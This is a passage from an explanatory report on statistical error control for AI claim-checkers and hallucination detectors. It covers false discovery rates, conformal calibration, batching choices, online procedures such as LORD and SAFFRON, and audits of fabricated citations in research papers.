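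Predicting future batches is harder, because a sample from one batch doesn't show how much batches differ. In the example with a shared source, nine batches out of ten would have no flags for reviewers to check. If the deployer pooled the flags from all ten, 100% of them would be wrong, even though BH had kept the FDR at 10%. The two figures differ because pooling gives more weight to batches with more flags, while the FDR weights every batch equally and counts a batch with no flags as zero.

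Reviewers make mistakes too. Let s be the share of false accusations that they recognise, and e the share of correct flags that they wrongly call false accusations. If p is the real share of wrong flags, the share they report is on average

q = s × p + e × (1 − p), so p = (q − e) / (s − e)

If reviewers recognise only 80% of false accusations (s = 0.8) and never reject a correct flag (e = 0), the bound of 10.2% becomes 10.2/0.8, or 12.8%. If they also reject 3% of correct flags, it falls to about 9.4%. A deployer that doesn't know e can set it to zero, which makes the bound too high rather than too low. But it needs to know s, and reviewers who know that the checker has flagged a claim may agree too readily. The deployer could measure both rates by mixing in claims whose truth is already known.

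Some flags will remain unresolved, as in the audit by Denny and colleagues. To get an upper bound, the deployer should count them as false accusations. If reviewers checked 100 flags, found 5 wrong and couldn't settle another 8, the deployer would calculate the bound from 13 false accusations in 100, which gives about 20%.

### Planting known true claims

The deployer can also hide claims that it knows to be true among the live ones and count how many the checker flags. This measures the false positive rate in the batch itself, including the effect of any outage or model change. The planted claims should resemble the live ones, and they must not come from the calibration set, because that set was already used in setting the cutoff.

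Suppose the deployer adds 1,000 planted claims to the example batch and uses the 5% cutoff. The checker flags about 50 planted claims and 650 live ones. This gives a false positive rate of about 5%, the same rate used earlier to estimate that up to 77% of the live flags are wrong.

At BH's much stricter cutoff, 1,000 planted claims are too few to confirm an FDR near 10%. The checker would flag fewer than one of them on average. Even if it flagged none, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the false positive rate would be 0.3%, which allows 29 false accusations among the 9,800 true claims, or about 65% of a typical list of 45 flags. The deployer would need tens of thousands of planted claims, perhaps accumulated over many batches, although a smaller number can still reveal a serious fault.

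Planted claims reveal only the faults that affect them. Efron found that the FDP in his correlated batches tended to exceed 10% when the scores of the true null hypotheses were more spread out than the theory assumed. Planted claims could reveal a change like that if it affected the whole checker, but they would not reveal a problem with a single source. If 1,000 live claims rested on a document the checker couldn't find, BH would flag all 1,000 while the planted claims passed as usual.

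Researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, use a similar check called an entrapment test. Their software matches measurements from a mass spectrometer to a database of peptides (fragments of proteins) and reports a list of detections at a stated FDR, often 1%. The researchers add peptides to the database that cannot be in the sample, for example from another species, so they know that any detection of one is wrong.

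Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis using entrapment*, found that researchers had often misread such tests. Some divided the number of planted detections by the length of the whole list and took the result as evidence that the software controlled the FDR. This calculation leaves out the errors among the original peptides, so it gives only a lower bound on the error rate. A lower bound can show that a tool fails, but not that it works. In the example with the 5% cutoff, the same mistake would give 50 out of 700, or 7%, when about 75% of the live flags were wrong.

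Using a corrected method, Wen and colleagues found that tools for data-dependent acquisition, in which the instrument selects individual peptides to analyse, generally seemed to keep their stated FDR. They used the same method to test three tools for data-independent acquisition, in which the instrument analyses many peptides together. None of the three kept its stated FDR for peptides consistently across all the datasets, and the results were much worse for whole proteins.

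## How well have such guarantees held on language-model outputs?

Researchers can test such guarantees on language models by running a method many times on benchmark questions with known answers and comparing its measured error rate with the target. The methods have mostly met their targets on average, but they usually limit some error other than the share of flags that are wrong.

### Different error rates from the same verdicts

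Suppose a checker judges 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. It makes 30 errors, flagging 28 true claims as false and accepting 2 false claims as true. It correctly flags the other 18 false claims and accepts the other 952 true ones.

| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances (false claims among those accepted) | 2 / 954 | 0.2% |
| Wrong verdicts (errors of either kind among all verdicts) | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
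| False positive rate (flags among true claims) | 28 / 980 | 2.9% |
| False accusations among flags | 28 / 46 | 61% |

A deployer could truthfully report that 97% of the checker's verdicts are right and 99.8% of the claims it accepts are true, although most of its flags are wrong. Most flags would be wrong however the 30 errors were split between false accusations and misses. If all 30 were false accusations, 60% of flags (30 of 50) would be wrong, and each miss would raise that share by removing a correct flag. A checker that accepted everything would be wrong on only 2% of claims, but it would find none of the false ones.

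A limit on wrong verdicts restricts false accusations if it is strict enough. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, the deployer can be sure that at most 10% of flags are wrong only if the checker makes no more than two errors, an error rate of 0.2%. The lowest target error rate in the experiments on model judges described below was 5%.

### Choosing which answers to trust

In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) used BH to decide which language-model outputs to trust. Their null hypothesis is that an output is bad. Rejecting that hypothesis means accepting the output, so their false discovery rate is the expected share of bad outputs among those accepted.

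The method needs a set of questions with reference answers. The language model answers them, and each answer is labelled good or bad by comparing it with the reference. Part of this set trains a small statistical model that predicts whether an answer is good, using signs such as how well 20 answers to the same question agree. The rest is the calibration set. A new output then gets the conformal p-value

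p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as well) / (n + 1)

where n counts all the calibration outputs, both good and bad. BH accepts the outputs with small enough p-values. Because the denominator includes the good outputs, the p-value already allows for how common bad ones are, and the error rate can come close to the target without a separate estimate of that share.

Gui and colleagues tested one such guarantee on trivia questions with two older models, OPT-13B and Llama-2-13B-chat. For targets from 5% to 95%, the share of bad answers among those accepted stayed within the target on average over 500 runs of 500 test questions each. At a target of 5%, the method accepted about half of Llama's good answers but almost none of OPT's.

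They also tried a simpler rule that accepts an answer when the model puts its chance of being right at 95% or more for a 5% target, 90% or more for a 10% target, and so on. The share of wrong answers among those accepted exceeded the targets because the models were overconfident. The rule also accepted fewer good answers.

When the method doesn't accept an output, it hasn't flagged that output as false. At most a quarter of Llama's answers were bad, so if the method accepts half of the good ones, at least 60% of the remaining answers are good. A deployer that treated all of those as false would be wrong about most of them, and the guarantee doesn't limit such errors. In a batch where only 2% of claims are false, accepting everything already meets a 5% target.

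The second application was radiology, where a model wrote reports on chest X-rays and the method chose which ones to pass on to doctors. It again met its targets, though it accepted a smaller share of the good reports than it had of the good trivia answers. A report counted as good if labelling software found that it agreed with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. The guarantee limits errors only as these labels define them, so an accepted report could be wrong about two findings and still count as good. Gui and colleagues also note that the software's score can differ from a human evaluation.

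### Setting a threshold in advance

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) replaced BH with a fixed uncertainty threshold, chosen using calibration questions. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the accepted answers and how many of them are wrong, then calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate. It chooses the loosest threshold for which this bound is within the target, provided the bound is also within the target at every stricter threshold. In practice, the search has to start at a threshold that accepts enough answers, because with a 15% target and 95% confidence, the bound can't meet the target with fewer than 19 accepted answers, even if all of them are correct.

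The resulting guarantee also concerns wrong acceptances. With 95% confidence, the calibration set yields a threshold whose underlying error rate is at most the target, which is different from limiting an average over batches.

Wang and colleagues tested their method, COIN, with five language models on two text benchmarks, running 100 trials on each benchmark, and also with five models that answer questions about images. The average error rate among accepted answers stayed below the targets. On a benchmark of common-sense questions with a 15% target, COIN accepted 85% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B, while Conformal Alignment accepted 49%.

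That comparison favours COIN, however, because the researchers recorded the share of correct answers accepted as zero in any trial where the measured error exceeded the target. Conformal Alignment limits only the average error and comes close to its target, so it should exceed the target in many individual trials. If it did so in half of them, the scoring rule alone would roughly halve its result. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to BH rejecting many correct answers, but the scoring probably accounts for part of it.

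Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tried to accept more answers by using a smaller safety margin than a confidence bound would. With a 15% target, each wrong answer accepted in calibration adds 0.85 to a running total, and each correct one subtracts 0.15. The total is at or below zero exactly when at most 15% of the accepted answers are wrong. Their method adds a margin of about 0.85 to this total and chooses the loosest threshold for which the result is at or below zero, both at that threshold and at every stricter one.

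Taken literally, this rule would almost never accept anything. Usually only one answer passes the strictest threshold, so the total is at most −0.15, which is too low to cover the margin. The check in the experiments presumably started at a looser threshold.

Lin and Dong compared several methods on 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test questions. They tested two models on two benchmarks, one with questions about a passage and one with multiple-choice medical questions. The ranges below cover all four combinations of model and benchmark, with a target of 15%.

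| How the threshold was set | Wrong answers among those accepted | Share of answers accepted | Splits in which the error exceeded 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the more confident half | 15.6–19.1% | 50% | 68–93% |
| Loosest threshold with at most 15% errors in calibration | 16.1–17.0% | 56–67% | 61–72% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound, as in COIN | 11.6–12.6% | 35–55% | 1–3% |
| Lin and Dong's method | 13.7–14.5% | 43–62% | 7–14% |

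The second row shows why some margin is necessary. Among many thresholds, a few look better in calibration than they are, and a search for the loosest acceptable threshold tends to pick one of those. Lin and Dong's margin is enough to keep the average error below the target, but the error still exceeded 15% in up to one in seven splits.

Their guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. With 100 calibration questions, 26% of the splits on the passage benchmark exceeded the target, compared with 12% with 1,500 questions. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for this kind of error measure that holds for calibration sets of limited size, provided the measure is smooth enough and the calibration is stable enough. They report that their method controlled the false discovery rate in medical question answering.

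A strict target can also be unattainable. When Lin and Dong lowered their target to 5%, no threshold qualified in 16% of splits on the passage benchmark and 22% of splits on the medical one.

### Judges that may abstain

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) comes closer to checking claims, because its system judges whether another model's answer is correct. A language model first judges the answer from memory. If it is too uncertain, it judges again using the top three results of a web search. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. Separate thresholds determine whether the first and second verdicts are accepted.

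The paper calls its error rate a false discovery rate, but it measures the share of all the judge's verdicts that are wrong, counting both wrong answers called correct and correct answers called wrong.

The four judges were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They judged answers to 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA and HotpotQA. Badshah and colleagues split each set of questions in half at random 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The table gives their averages for answers by Qwen3-8B, with a target of 10%. Each cell shows the share of verdicts that were wrong, then the share of answers on which the judge gave a verdict.

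| Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8%, 39% | 5%, 3% | 1%, 1% | 5%, 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8%, 63% | 5%, 2% | 9%, 87% | 5%, 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9%, 78% | 5%, 5% | 9%, 89% | 8%, 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9%, 61% | 9%, 20% | 9%, 88% | 8%, 30% |

The average error stayed at or below the target in every setting, including those where a second model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote the answers. To meet the target, the judges often left answers undecided. At a target of 5%, no judge decided more than 21% of the answers in any dataset. At 20%, the share ranged from 14% to 100%. Web search greatly increased the share decided on the harder datasets. At a 20% target, for example, it raised the share that Qwen3-8B decided on NQ-Open from 7% to 82%.

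The basic guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because it covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Badshah and colleagues search the calibration data for the pair that lets the judge decide the most cases. A set of 1,000 calibration answers can give up to a million pairs, and some will have passed by luck. They acknowledge this and also report a version with a Bonferroni correction for the search. With that correction, a pair with no errors needs up to 160 accepted verdicts to meet a 10% target, compared with 29 for a fixed pair.

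The correction is expensive. The next table shows the share of answers that Qwen3-8B decided when it judged its own model's answers.

| Target and version | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, uncorrected | 63% | 2% | 87% | 4% |
| 10%, corrected | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20%, uncorrected | 100% | 82% | 100% | 74% |
| 20%, corrected | 93% | 5% | 100% | 30% |

Badshah and colleagues argue that the Bonferroni correction is far too strict here because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers. That is plausible, and the average errors support it, but an average below the target doesn't show that 95% of calibration sets produce thresholds that keep the error within the target. The measured error typically varied by one to two percentage points between splits. If it averages 9% and follows a bell curve, it exceeds a 10% target in roughly a sixth to a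 third of splits. Some of that variation comes from the limited size of the test half, so the underlying error rate probably exceeds the target less often.

The labels are uncertain too, because another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, labeled answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. The measured error is therefore the judge's disagreement with that model. The labeling method also greatly affected how many cases were decided. On NQ-Open with a 15% target, Qwen3-14B decided 56% of cases under these labels and none when an answer had to match the reference exactly.

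Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later for Qwen3-8B on two of the datasets. Many of the top results had changed, but the old thresholds still kept the average error below the targets. This is encouraging for deployers whose checkers rely on web search, though Badshah and colleagues warn that a change of task, judge or answering model would require a new calibration.

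None of these error rates separates true claims wrongly flagged from false claims missed. The paper describes the judge marking correct answers wrong because the search results don't contain their exact wording. The citation checkers made a similar mistake when they flagged real papers because one database didn't list them. If such errors were common and false claims were rare, most flags could be wrong even while the judge's overall error rate stayed within its limit.

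### Combining several scores for one response

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* uses the null hypothesis that the model is not hallucinating, which suits the goal of limiting false accusations. The method combines several measures of how much a model's answers to the same question disagree. It computes a conformal p-value for each measure by comparing it with its values on questions the model usually answers correctly.

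The method then applies a version of the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to the p-values for that one response. With four measures and a target of 10%, the thresholds for the p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, are about 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The method lowers these slightly to account for uncertainty in the calibration. It flags the response if any of the four p-values is at or below its threshold.

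BH-type procedures usually limit the share of wrong flags, but here the batch is four tests of one response. If the response is correct, all four null hypotheses are true, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of a false alarm. The method therefore limits the false positive rate for each response, regardless of how many responses are checked or what share of them are wrong.

In the 2025 preprint, the method detected 57% to 71% of hallucinations on one benchmark and 82% to 91% on another, at a false alarm rate of 10%. If a checker had those rates on the example batch of 10,000 claims, it would wrongly flag 980 claims and correctly flag between 114 and 182, so between 84% and 90% of its flags would be wrong.

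The experiments in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* also don't test the guarantee. The researchers adjusted the thresholds to produce a 10% false alarm rate and then measured detection. They say their usual calibration set of 1,000 questions was too small for a strong theoretical guarantee. The experiments do support combining scores. No single measure was best across all the models and datasets, and some did very badly on one of them, while the combination was usually close to the best. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

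### Reversing the null hypothesis

The method of Gui and colleagues can limit false accusations if the deployer exchanges the two labels. The null hypothesis becomes "this claim is true", and the score measures suspicion instead of quality. The p-value of a new claim is then

p = (1 + number of true calibration claims at least as suspicious) / (n + 1)

Running BH at 10% on these p-values keeps the expected share of true claims among those flagged as false at or below 10%. The proof works for any yes-or-no property of an output, including whether it is false, so it applies here unchanged. It still requires the calibration claims to be exchangeable with the new ones.

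Suppose the deployer has labelled a random sample of 10,000 claims, and three of the true ones look at least as suspicious as a new claim. The new claim's p-value is 4/10,001, or about 0.0004. If BH flags 45 claims in a batch of 10,000, its cutoff is 0.00045, so the new claim is one of the 45.

The calibration set can be a labelled sample of all claims, as here, or only known true claims, as in the earlier version of the conformal p-value. When 2% of claims are false, the two give almost the same p-values. With a mixed sample, someone has to find and label the false claims correctly.

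Flagging rare false claims takes much more data than accepting common good answers. Gui and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled examples were enough for accepting good answers. To accept half of a batch at a 5% target, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs a smallest possible p-value of at most 0.025, which requires at least 39 calibration outputs. Flagging 45 claims out of 10,000 at a 10% target requires at least 2,222.

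Methods with a fixed threshold can be reversed too. The deployer applies the Clopper–Pearson bound only to the verdicts that call a claim false, and counts the false accusations among them. For a 10% target with 95% confidence, a threshold passes if it produces 29 flags with no false accusations, or 46 flags with one. Reviewers label only the flagged claims, which saves a great deal of work, but the checker may have to go through many claims to produce enough flags. In the bell-curve example, a cutoff at which 5% of flags are wrong yields only about 24 flags per 10,000 claims, so 29 flags would take about 12,000 claims.

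This version also depends on the base rate of false claims. Suppose 2% of claims are false and 10% of the flags at a given threshold are wrong. If an improved model halves the base rate, about 18% of the flags at the same threshold will be wrong. BH would tighten its cutoff automatically. A deployer that prefers a fixed threshold should recalibrate whenever the AI system changes, and should either choose the threshold in advance or correct for having searched for it.

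A deployer can accept some claims in a batch under a limit on wrong acceptances, flag others under a limit on wrong flags, and send the rest to reviewers. Each limit needs its own p-values and target.

The experiments don't show how well the reversed method would work. Gui and colleagues ran BH across a batch of outputs to accept good ones, and *Principled Detection* looked for bad outputs by running its procedure across the scores of a single response. Neither ran BH across a batch of claims to flag the false ones and then counted how many true claims were flagged by mistake. The closest evidence comes from two related tasks described earlier. BH's false discovery rate exceeded its target when Niu and colleagues calibrated it on unrepresentative data, while Madras and colleagues came close to their target with e-BH.

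## Which claims belong in one batch?

BH at 10% limits the expected share of flags that are wrong in whatever batch the deployer applies it to. The deployer decides what counts as one claim, which claims go in together and when the batch closes. Each decision can change how many flags are wrong, even if the evidence stays the same.

### One false sentence or five false claims

Suppose a model writes that a 2019 trial in Oslo enrolled 400 patients and halved their mortality, but there was no such trial. The deployer can check this sentence as one claim or split it into five, about the trial's existence, date, location, size and result. A checker that can't find the trial will probably flag all five.

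Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences are invented and have p-values of practically zero. If each sentence is one claim, BH at 10% catches all 20 and wrongly flags about 2 true sentences. If the software instead splits each invented sentence into five claims and leaves the others whole, the batch has 1,080 claims, and the 100 certain flags loosen BH's cutoff from about 0.002 to 0.010. BH then wrongly flags about 10 true sentences. These make up 9% of the 110 flags, which meets the 10% target. But the flags cover only about 30 sentences, and a third of those are true.

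Splitting the true sentences as well doesn't solve this. The batch would then have 4,900 true claims, and BH would wrongly flag about 11 of them. If the checker's errors are independent, those 11 will usually come from 11 different sentences, while the 100 correct flags still come from only 20. Because correct flags tend to cluster in a few bad passages while wrong ones tend to scatter, the share of wrong flags usually looks lower when the deployer counts small pieces. The safest unit to count is whatever a flag will affect, and the deployer should choose it before seeing any results.

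### From references to papers

Under long-standing norms in academic publishing, a single fabricated citation would in principle be grounds for rejecting the whole paper, according to Fortune (2026).

Problems that are rare among references can be fairly common among papers. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the published papers of four machine-learning and security conferences. They counted only references to non-existent works or with substantially wrong author lists, ignoring errors such as a wrong year or venue. Usually under 1% of references had either problem, but about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references. These figures are compatible, because if 1% of references were false at random, about 6% of papers with 40 references would contain two or more.

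The gap is wider in biomedicine. According to Aaron Tay of Singapore Management University's library, an audit by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000. The fabricated references appeared in 2,810 of roughly 2.5 million papers, or one in 890.

The share of papers affected also depends on the definition and the tool. Russinovich and colleagues report roughly five times as many affected papers at NeurIPS 2025 as the 53 that GPTZero found, even though they required two bad references per paper. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of 56,381 AI and security papers, but its sample goes back to 2020. A deployer can't apply one audit's base rate for papers to a checker that uses another definition.

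### Do several flags make a stronger case?

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, used software to search 17,842 computational linguistics papers for references whose titles had no close match in several databases. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked each flagged paper by hand until they found a fabricated reference or ran out of candidates. They confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 of the flagged papers and none in the other 90%. Because they stopped at the first confirmed case in each paper, their results don't show what share of the flagged references were genuine.

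The outcome depended heavily on how many references the software had flagged in the paper.

| Papers with at least this many flagged references | Papers | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Share of the 295 confirmed papers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,950 | 295 | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 694 | 172 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 168 | 96 | 43% | 33% |
| 4 | 77 | 59 | 23% | 20% |

Papers with more flags are more likely to contain a fabrication, by more than the number of flags alone would explain. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication in 5.45% of papers with exactly one flag. If every flag had that chance independently, they would have confirmed one in 20% of papers with exactly four flags, but they did so in 61%. They explain that mistakes in reading or matching a reference rarely happen several times in one paper, and they recommend further checks when a paper has three or four flags.

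That may not hold for other software. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) checked 5,514 citations in survey papers about AI and couldn't resolve 939 of them. It attributes 78.5% of these failures to syntax errors, which better text extraction might fix, and classes only 5.1% as "ghosts". The failure rate varied widely between papers and reached 58.8% in one. If a program can't read a paper's reference format, that one mistake may cause it to flag dozens of genuine references, so the flags shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

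Even a confirmed fabrication doesn't show who is to blame. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can copy a false entry from a search engine or a reference manager, and they argue against immediate penalties.

### Testing papers first and references second

A deployer that intends to accuse papers can test them directly. The null hypothesis for a paper is that all its references are genuine. The paper's p-value is the smallest of the BH-adjusted p-values for its references. This is Simes's test again, so it is valid if the references' p-values are independent or positively dependent in the PRDS sense. Running BH on the papers' p-values then limits the expected share of accused papers that have no false references.

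The deployer still has to identify the false references, which it can do by running BH again within each flagged paper at a stricter level. If the first stage flagged R of G papers at level α, the second stage uses level αR/G. For example, if 30 of 1,000 papers were flagged at 10%, the second level is 0.3%. The first stage flags a paper exactly when BH at this stricter level would flag at least one of its references, so every flagged paper has at least one flagged reference.

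The stricter level is needed because the deployer picked these papers for looking bad. If a paper with no false references is accused by chance, every flag inside it is wrong. When papers are independent of one another, the earlier proof for BH also works here. With the other papers held fixed, let r be the number of papers accused when a given paper is among them. The expected share of wrong flags inside that paper is at most αr/G, so it adds at most α/G to the average across the r accused papers. Summing over all G papers shows that the expected value of this average is at most α. The average weights accused papers equally, regardless of how many flags each contains.

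### Calibrating on grouped claims

Conformal p-values need extra care when several claims come from the same response. One remedy, mentioned earlier, is to take only one calibration claim from each response. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, show that the resulting p-values are valid if responses are exchangeable and claims within each response are exchangeable. But BH can still fail to control the FDR with these p-values, because new claims from the same response depend on one another. Lee and Ren give an example where the FDR is well above the target.

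They solve this with e-values. For each new response, the method looks for a suspicion cutoff at which the estimated share of wrong flags is acceptable, and it counts only flags from *other* responses when making that estimate. A response full of suspicious claims therefore can't loosen its own cutoff. Each claim past the cutoff gets the e-value

(K + 1) / (1 + number of sampled true calibration claims past the cutoff)

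where K is the number of calibration responses. The other claims get 0, and e-BH makes the final decision.

Suppose there are 999 calibration responses, and one of the sampled true claims is past the cutoff. Each new claim past it then has an e-value of 1,000/2 = 500. If 25 claims in a batch of 1,000 are past the cutoff, e-BH at 10% requires e-values of at least 1,000/(0.10 × 25) = 400, so it flags all 25. Lee and Ren recommend a slightly lower target when choosing the cutoffs, such as 9% for a final target of 10%. Otherwise, small differences between the cutoffs can leave every e-value just below the required value.

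Random sampling makes the result depend partly on which claims are drawn, especially with few calibration responses. A second version uses every calibration claim, weighting each by 1 divided by the number of claims in its response. This version is more stable but tends to detect slightly fewer false claims. Its ability to detect them depends mostly on the number of calibration responses, not on how many claims each one contains.

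Both versions assume that a response's length gives no information about its claims. This could easily be wrong for language models, for example if long answers contain more obscure details. A deployer could calibrate separately on short and long responses.

### When one list hides two different ones

Suppose a checker flags 900 legal claims, 40 of them wrongly, and 100 medical claims, 60 of them wrongly. Overall, 100 of the 1,000 flags are wrong, which meets a 10% target, but a doctor who sees only the medical flags will find that 60% are wrong.

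Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, asks when tests should share an analysis, and gives a formula that connects the two rates. In terms of flags, it is

wrong share in a class = overall wrong share × (the class's share of wrong flags / its share of all flags)

Medical claims account for 10% of all flags but 60% of the wrong ones. Since 10% of all flags are wrong, the share of medical flags that are wrong is 10% × 60/10 = 60%. Pooling is harmless for a class of claims if the class accounts for the same share of the wrong flags as of all flags.

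Efron's main example is a brain-scan study that compared six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations. When he applied BH at 10% to all the locations together, he found 198 significant differences, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When he analysed the halves separately, he found 281 in the front and none in the back. Pooling had made the cutoff too strict for the front and too loose for the back.

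Separating the classes isn't enough if the p-values are wrong within a class. In one band near the front, all the scores were shifted upward. Efron reanalysed the band's 1,956 locations, using its own typical scores as the baseline, and found nothing significant. Similarly, if even true medical claims look suspicious to the checker, the medical class needs its own calibration set as well as its own batch.

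### What separate batches cost

If a deployer splits a batch in two and applies the Bonferroni correction at 5% to each half, the chance of at least one false accusation roughly doubles. Splitting doesn't inflate the FDR in the same way, because the FDR is the share of flags that are wrong. If about 10% of the flags in each half are wrong, about 10% are wrong overall. Efron shows that analyzing groups of claims separately doesn't raise the combined FDR as long as each group is expected to produce a reasonable number of flags.

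To see the effect on detection, suppose the example batch contains 1,000 medical claims and 9,000 others, with 100 false claims in each class. The checker's scores follow the same bell curves as before, and the target false discovery rate is 10%.

| | Medical (10% false) | Other (1.1% false) |
|---|---|---|
| One batch | 20 caught, 2% of flags wrong | 20 caught, 17% of flags wrong |
| Separate batches | 47 caught, 9% of flags wrong | 14 caught, 10% of flags wrong |

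Separate batches catch 61 false claims instead of 40, because the cutoff can be looser where false claims are common. The other class loses six of its 20 detections. That class also needs more calibration data. To make about 15 flags among 9,000 claims, BH needs at least 6,000 known true claims from that class, compared with about 2,200 for the pooled batch.

Very small classes give imprecise estimates of the wrong share. Efron suggests that an analysis should expect at least ten or so flags, which keeps the estimate's relative error to about 30%. At the pooled batch's rate of 45 flags per 10,000 claims, a class needs about 2,200 claims to expect ten flags.

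Data from the whole batch can help judge the claims in a small class if the true claims in that class get the same scores as other true claims. Suppose a class makes up 1% of all claims but 10% of those at a certain level of suspicion. Since its true claims are no more suspicious than other true claims, the surplus must be false. If 60% of all claims at that level are true, only 6% of those in this class are. Efron applied this method to a cancer study of 10,100 genes in which the usual analysis, at a false discovery rate of 10%, had found one gene. Among 40 genes already linked to the protein under study, six had an estimated chance of less than 10% of being false findings.

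### Easy cases loosen the cutoff for hard ones

The nine flags in the back of the brain arose because each flag loosens BH's cutoff for everything else in the batch.

If someone adds 1,000 dead links to the example batch and the checker catches every one, BH's cutoff rises from 0.00045 to about 0.011. Among the original 10,000 claims, BH now catches 116 false ones instead of 40, but it also flags about 109 true ones instead of 4. These wrong flags make up 9% of the full list, which is within the target, but 48% of the flags on the original claims.

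This is related to the problem of the weakest flags, but here the deployer can see the cause in advance. If a simple rule can settle some claims with near certainty, the deployer should apply the same rule to the calibration claims, then handle the easy claims first and leave them out of the batch. The deployer should also report the error rate for these easy claims separately. Otherwise, a vendor could make a checker look better by including many trivial errors in the test.

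### Why daily batches don't add up

When an AI system produces claims every day, running BH on each day's batch keeps each day's FDR within the target, but the share of wrong flags over a year may exceed it.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims a day. On each of 30 days in a year, one claim is blatantly false, and on the other 335 days every claim is true. BH at 10% flags all 30 false claims. If the p-values are independent, it also wrongly flags about 41 true claims over the 335 days and about seven over the 30 days, so about 60% of the year's flags are wrong. As in the earlier example of pooled flags, days without flags lower the average FDR but don't lower this percentage.

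In *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in simulations. When they split 3,000 tests into batches of 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran BH at 5% on each batch, the overall FDR could be much higher than 5%. This agrees with Efron's result, since his condition fails when batches have few flags.

The deployer could instead rerun BH each day on all claims so far, but this may withdraw earlier flags, possibly after someone has acted on them. For example, at a 10% target, BH flags a first claim with a p-value of 0.10. If the next claim has a p-value of 0.20, the threshold for the first drops to 0.05, and BH no longer flags it.

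### Spending and regaining an error budget

Online procedures decide on each claim as it arrives, without knowing what comes later. They treat the thresholds as spending from a budget, and each flag earns some of the budget back. One of the best known is LORD, which *PAPRIKA* (2020) spells out as "Level based On Recent Discovery". As Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, explain, an improved version of LORD keeps

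(sum of all thresholds so far) / (number of flags so far) ≤ α

with the number of flags counted as 1 until there is one. The sum of the thresholds is a cautious estimate of the number of false accusations, just as m times the cutoff is in BH.

To apply it, the deployer chooses a starting budget W₀ below α and a series of weights that add up to 1, then spreads the budget over the coming claims according to the weights. The first flag adds α − W₀ to the budget, and each later flag adds α. The deployer spreads each addition over the claims that follow that flag, using the same weights from the beginning of the series.

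SAFFRON, the method of Ramdas and colleagues, also estimates how many claims are true, as Storey's method does for BH. A claim adds nothing to the estimated number of false discoveries if its p-value is at or below a value λ, usually 0.5. If its p-value is above λ, it adds its threshold divided by 1 − λ, which is twice the threshold when λ is 0.5.

The table shows both procedures with α = 10%, W₀ = 5%, λ = 0.5 and weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

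| Claim | p-value | LORD threshold | LORD flags it? | SAFFRON threshold | SAFFRON flags it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.025 | No | 0.0125 | No |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.031 | No | 0.025 | No |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.016 | Yes | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.058 | Yes | 0.0375 | No |

LORD tests the first claim at a level of half of W₀ and the second at a quarter of W₀. Flagging the second claim adds 0.05 to the budget. The third claim's level is half of that plus an eighth of W₀, or 0.025 + 0.00625 ≈ 0.031. Flagging the fourth claim adds 0.10, so the fifth claim's level is 0.05 from that flag plus about 0.008 from W₀ and the earlier flag.

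SAFFRON's threshold stays at 0.0125 for the second claim because the first claim, with a p-value of 0.30, used none of the error budget. But SAFFRON also halves every allocation from that budget, so it helps only when many claims have small p-values. In a stream where 2% of claims are false, nearly half of the claims use twice as much of the budget, and SAFFRON has little advantage.

If no claim in the stream is false, LORD's thresholds before the first flag add up to at most W₀. The chance that it ever flags a claim is therefore at most 5%, however many years it runs. Daily BH at 10% would falsely flag a claim about every ten days.

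However, the outcome depends on the order of the claims. The same false claim is tested against a loose threshold if it comes just after a flag, but a very strict one if it comes after a long run without flags. The weights above shrink much too fast for real use, and Ramdas and colleagues suggest weights that fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/jˢ for the j-th claim, with s above 1.

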